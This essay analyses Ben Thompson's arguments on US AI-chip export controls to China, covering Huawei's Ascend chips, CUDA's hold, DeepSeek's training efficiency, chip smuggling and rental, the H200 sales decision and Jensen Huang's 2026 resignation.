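Global Times reported that Chinese companies bought $2.4 billion worth of Nvidia chips in 2026, even though Beijing discouraged the purchases. This fits McGuire's account, since it suggests that Huawei couldn't supply enough chips of the same quality.

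### Is CUDA losing its hold?

The evidence supports Thompson's argument better on software. In June 2026, according to Global Times, Huawei and the Hubei unit of the telecoms company China Mobile tested an inference system on Ascend hardware in a live network. They designed it for long inputs, such as the accumulated context of a conversation with an AI model. The H200 is well suited to that work because of its fast memory. One test reported by state media is weak evidence, but it shows a large customer helping Huawei adapt Ascend, as Thompson's argument implies. The work was also for inference, where he had expected Ascend to compete.

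Chen Jing, an analyst at a Chinese research institute, told Global Times that Chinese chips could already do many inference tasks, but that training a leading model requires thousands or tens of thousands of chips to work together reliably for months. Switching suppliers at that scale means adapting a lot of software. He thought Chinese companies could keep their current operations going for six to twelve months with existing H20s and H200s, but would run into difficulty when they needed to train their next models. He also expected CUDA's advantage to weaken once customers could run their models reliably on other chips.

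Huawei has been trying to make it easier for developers to switch from Nvidia's chips to its own. In 2025 Rhodium Group described reports that Huawei was developing software to translate CUDA-based models to run on its Ascend chips. Huawei had done something similar with phones. HarmonyOS ran Android apps until developers had written enough new ones for Huawei to drop Android in 2024. ITIF argued that developers who have made a costly switch may not want to switch back, so even a short ban could do lasting damage to Nvidia.

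But it's hard to attribute Huawei's progress to the ban. Huawei and China Mobile ran their test five months before Nvidia said it had stopped its licensed shipments, when Washington was allowing H200 sales. Many restricted chips had also reached China despite the rules. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the chips' total power use at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Chinese companies could rent other restricted chips in foreign data centres. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) thought this made China at least slightly less motivated to use its own chips.

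Huawei was therefore developing its software while Chinese companies still had a lot of Nvidia hardware. Thompson's opponents can take this as a sign that more Nvidia sales wouldn't have stopped Huawei. His supporters can reply that Huawei would have improved faster without so much smuggling and renting of Nvidia chips.

Thompson has since become less confident in CUDA. In November 2026, he listed three reasons in *Obituaries* (Thompson, 2026) why its hold was weakening. Most developers now build on AI models and never use CUDA. Anthropic had learned to run its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. The most serious reason, he thought, was that AI had become so good at writing software that any advantage based on software would eventually disappear.

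Thompson was writing about Nvidia's business rather than China, but the point affects his case for selling there. If AI can easily rewrite CUDA programs for Ascend, Chinese companies will be able to leave Nvidia whether or not they can buy its chips. They could also return just as easily, which makes ITIF's worry about a permanent switch less pressing. Nvidia would have to keep its Chinese customers by offering better chips and better links between those chips, and Huawei's progress would depend more on its factories than on how many developers had learned CANN.

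## How much does withholding computing power slow Chinese AI?

Thompson's third premise is that the United States can't cut China off from AI, even by withholding chips. He discussed the main evidence for this in Stratechery's *DeepSeek FAQ*, published on 27 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering) that was competitive with OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's share price crashed on the 27th, as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

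Thompson wrote that the easiest argument to make was that the chip ban now mattered more, because America's lead in software was evaporating. No government can embargo know-how, but chips are physical objects that the United States can keep away from China. But he also wrote that the ban seemed to have led directly to DeepSeek's efficient methods, which would help Chinese companies get more out of smuggled Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascends.

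### What DeepSeek did with its H800s

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it trained on 2,048 H800s. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took 2.664 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer inputs and 5,000 for the last stage of training. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers only the run that produced V3, not the earlier research and experiments.

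Many people thought DeepSeek couldn't have trained V3 so cheaply, but Thompson's figures suggest that it was plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Thompson calculated that training took 333.3 billion operations per token, or about 4.9 × 10²⁴ for the whole text. DeepSeek's chips could do 3.97 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in total. Running perfectly, they would have finished in about two weeks and used 700,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using nearly four times as many, which leaves plenty of room for the time chips spend waiting for data.

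DeepSeek compensated for the H800's slow links to other chips by assigning 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to managing communication. CUDA doesn't allow that, so its engineers wrote instructions in PTX, a lower-level language for Nvidia chips. Thompson called this an "insane level of optimization" that made sense only for a company limited to H800s. With H100s, he thought, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and optimised much less, as American labs did.

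This is good evidence that the export rules changed how DeepSeek worked, but weaker evidence that they helped Chinese AI. DeepSeek gave up 15% of each chip's processing units to make up for slow links, and Thompson himself wrote that the company would be more effective with more computing power. Some of its other ways of saving computation, such as using only part of the model for each token, are worthwhile on any chip, so it might have adopted them without the rules. PTX works only on Nvidia's chips, so Huawei's customers could use DeepSeek's ideas but would have to write their own code.

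DeepSeek is also a poor test of a strict ban. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and Thompson thought DeepSeek had probably used legal chips. V3 therefore shows what a very good company could do under the loose first version of the rules.

### Efficiency and the number of chips

Supporters of export controls had an answer to DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss*, ChinaTalk pointed out that training a model of a given quality has always become cheaper over time. A cheaper method lets a small company reach a level that only large ones could before, which the article calls the "access effect". But companies with more chips can use the same method to build better models, which it calls the "performance effect".

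Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for training to a quarter. A company with 2,000 chips can now do what used to take 8,000. A company with 100,000 can do what used to take 400,000, so it still has fifty times as much computing power. The difference in quality between their models may be quite small. But efficiency multiplies the computing power a company already has, so the company with more chips keeps its advantage as long as it can learn the method too. DeepSeek made its methods easy to learn by publishing its research.

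A chip shortage also limits how much AI China can run. The same ChinaTalk article argued that even if training never required 100,000 chips, the controls would reduce how widely Chinese companies could deploy their models, and therefore how fast the companies could grow.

Reasoning models make this problem worse because they use more computing to improve their answers. Thompson quoted DeepSeek's results for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, on a difficult mathematics competition. Training raised its score from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised it to 86.7%, but every extra answer used more chip time. Training these models also takes a lot of inference, because the model has to generate several answers to each question for a program to grade.

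Thompson didn't expect efficiency to end the demand for chips either. He agreed with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that people would use far more AI as it became cheaper. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and supports the controls, made a similar argument in his 2026 reply to Huang, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He wrote that everyone was short of computing power and that China could make very few chips of its own.

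The limit on running models matters less outside China. DeepSeek lets anyone download R1 and run it on their own hardware, so an American or European company can use a Chinese model on Nvidia chips that China can't buy.

In January 2025 Thompson called DeepSeek "absolutely the leader in efficiency", but by November 2026, in *AI on the Ballot*, he described Chinese models as "inefficient and costlier-to-serve" than those of the leading American labs. If he was right both times, the American labs caught up on efficiency while keeping their advantage in chips, which is roughly what the performance effect predicts.

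### Learning from American models

Chinese companies may also have kept up by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Thompson had no proof that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but he thought it would be odd if the company hadn't. He also took gaps in R1's abilities as a sign that it had learned partly from OpenAI's o1-Pro.

If he was right, DeepSeek got some of the benefit of American computing power without buying the chips, and V3's low cost leaves out what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on the models it learned from. In that case, a good Chinese model is weak evidence that chips don't matter or that the chip ban made Chinese engineers more inventive.

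It is uncertain how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Thompson thought distillation was widespread and said it was why more and more models were reaching the quality of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Distillation doesn't clearly favour either side of the argument about chips. It supports Thompson's doubt that the United States can cut China off, because the chip ban does nothing to stop distillation. He wrote that the only remedy is for AI companies to cut off access, for example by blocking users or limiting how many requests they can make. But a company that relies on distillation needs someone else to build the better model first, and it still needs chips to train and run its own.

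### A short race or a long one

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Thompson accepted in January 2025 that the ban might help in the short term, but he thought that in the long run it would create competitors in chips and chipmaking equipment, two industries that the United States and its allies dominated.

If the next few years decide who leads in AI, the short-term benefit of withholding computing power could outweigh the long-term harm. China might have an excellent chip industry by 2035, but that would be too late to matter. If the race lasts for decades, a delay of a few years is much less useful, and the United States might regret giving China such a strong reason to make its own chips.

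Thompson's own view of AI makes it hard to dismiss the possibility of a short race. In *DeepSeek FAQ* he wrote that human-level AI seemed close and that "we are watching the assembly of an AI takeoff scenario in realtime". In a takeoff, AI systems help to build better ones, so an early lead could grow very quickly. But he concluded that nobody could stop this, and that the world needed more AIs and more openness. An export-control advocate could accept his account of the technology and still conclude that this was the worst time to sell China chips.

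Mowshowitz adds that selling chips may speed up the AI race. In *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips* (2026), he argued that Nvidia's efforts to supply China had forced American AI companies "to push forward faster and harder" and made sensible AI policy more difficult. He is probably right that Chinese competition adds some pressure, but American companies also push each other. Thompson interpreted Anthropic's financial disclosures to mean that competition with the other leading labs determined its research spending.

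A long race doesn't automatically support Thompson's case. In October 2023 he expected the controls to bring their benefits in 2030 and beyond, because China lacked EUV machines. Fifteen months later, he expected the chip ban to do harm in the long run. These views are consistent only if equipment controls keep China behind while the chip ban mostly gives it a reason to catch up, which is the logic of his February 2025 proposal. But if the equipment controls work that well, the United States could keep the chip ban too.

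America's computing power may also grow more slowly than either side assumed. Thompson noted after the November 2026 elections that Texas accounted for more than a quarter of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States by 2030. Its governor had stopped new data-centre permits in September, and the Democrat who beat him had also promised a moratorium. If measures like these last, the gap in computing power between the two countries could narrow even without more Nvidia chips going to China.

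### The H200 decision

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power and would help Chinese companies most with training.

According to the summary in Stratechery's *Trade*, Thompson agreed with the decision, which he thought had "effectively unwound" the Biden administration's chip controls. The sliding scale in his title, a limit that rises as the best chips improve, had been the American approach until September 2022. That month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should seek as large a lead as possible. The rules that followed set fixed limits, which fall further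 behind the best chips every year.

Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations opposed selling the H200 to China, arguing that Huawei was too far behind for the United States to give up its advantage. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which wanted Nvidia to have access to the Chinese market, partly agreed with the decision to allow the sales. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that the effect of the sales would depend on how many chips China got.

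Carnegie's point is probably the most useful, because the numbers vary so much. US officials had licensed 879,000 chips by May 2026. If all of them had been H200s, selling them would have changed China's position a great deal. The chips would have had over five times the processing power of the 200,000 Ascends that the Commerce Department thought Huawei made in 2025, and about one and a half times that of the 700,000 in the highest estimates.

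China received far fewer chips than were approved. If each chip cost $30,000, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for one quarter would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the approved number. The government's 25% share of those sales would be $600 million. So the H200 decision, which both sides had treated as a turning point, seems to have added only modestly to China's computing power before it ended.

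### Smuggled and rented chips

More chips probably reached China illegally than under licence. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips had entered the country. That is enough power for roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips, allowing one to two kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers and cooling. Even the lower number is several times what Nvidia seems to have sold under licence in that quarter. Estimates of smuggling are uncertain because everyone involved has reason to hide it, but halving this one would still leave more smuggled chips than licensed ones.

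This makes it hard to judge the ban by China's progress. Thompson can argue that such a leaky ban gives China a reason to support Huawei without depriving it of much computing power. His opponents can reply that Chinese AI advanced with the help of chips the ban was supposed to stop, so the answer is better enforcement. Both points are fair, but the second means nobody has yet seen what a strictly enforced ban would do.

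On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to make it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips in foreign data centres. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) described it as an interim final rule covering sales to third-party data centres. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), reported that American companies would need licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, so that Chinese customers couldn't use data centres there remotely.

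EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says the rule took effect on 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect in 90 days. The rule doesn't affect chips already in China. It could slow Chinese companies that train their models abroad, and it gives them another reason to make Ascend work.

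The rule had taken a long time to arrive, but the Journal linked its release to the scandal around Jensen Huang. He had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive four days earlier, after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. US officials disagree about whether she was a Chinese spy. Mowshowitz reported that intelligence officials had called that description "not quite accurate", though he still thought she probably was one.

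Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month, according to a headline on RealClearPolitics' *Jensen Huang and the Price of Losing Genius* (2026). *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) reported that President Trump had said Huang's return "isn't a bad idea". But Huang came back with much less influence over export policy. *Congress Roasts Jensen Huang* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described senators from both parties as furious with him when he testified.

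One of them, Jim Banks, was angry about Nvidia's lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Unlike the chip ban, the bill would still let China buy whatever American companies didn't want, though that might be very little while chips are scarce.

### Thompson and Sharp on Huang's fall

In *Obituaries*, published on the day of the new rule, Thompson argued that the true cause of Huang's downfall was his long conflict with Washington over the chip ban. The government had come to regard Nvidia as a defence contractor, and Huang never adjusted. Thompson traced the conflict to the A800, whose release he had called unsurprising in 2022. He now wrote that Nvidia had followed the letter of the rules and "never the spirit".

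This is harsher on Nvidia than Thompson's earlier writing, but it doesn't undermine his case for sales, since someone can think both that Nvidia should have respected the ban and that Washington should have lifted it. His position had changed more clearly by March 2026, when he no longer proposed selling China Nvidia's best chips.

He was also wary of the spying allegation. In a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), he noted that the allegation came from the parts of the national security establishment that "stridently disagree" with Huang about selling to China.

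Andrew Sharp, who hosts podcasts with Thompson and Bill Bishop, was less sympathetic. Thompson and Sharp's weekly newsletter summarised his essay, *Jensen Huang Was Always Going to Lose*, as arguing that Huang had spent four years "substituting his own judgment for that of the U.S. government" and that his downfall was inevitable. Thompson has spent much of the same period arguing that the government's judgement about chips was wrong. Sharp objects that the decision wasn't Huang's to make, which would hold even if Thompson is right about the policy.
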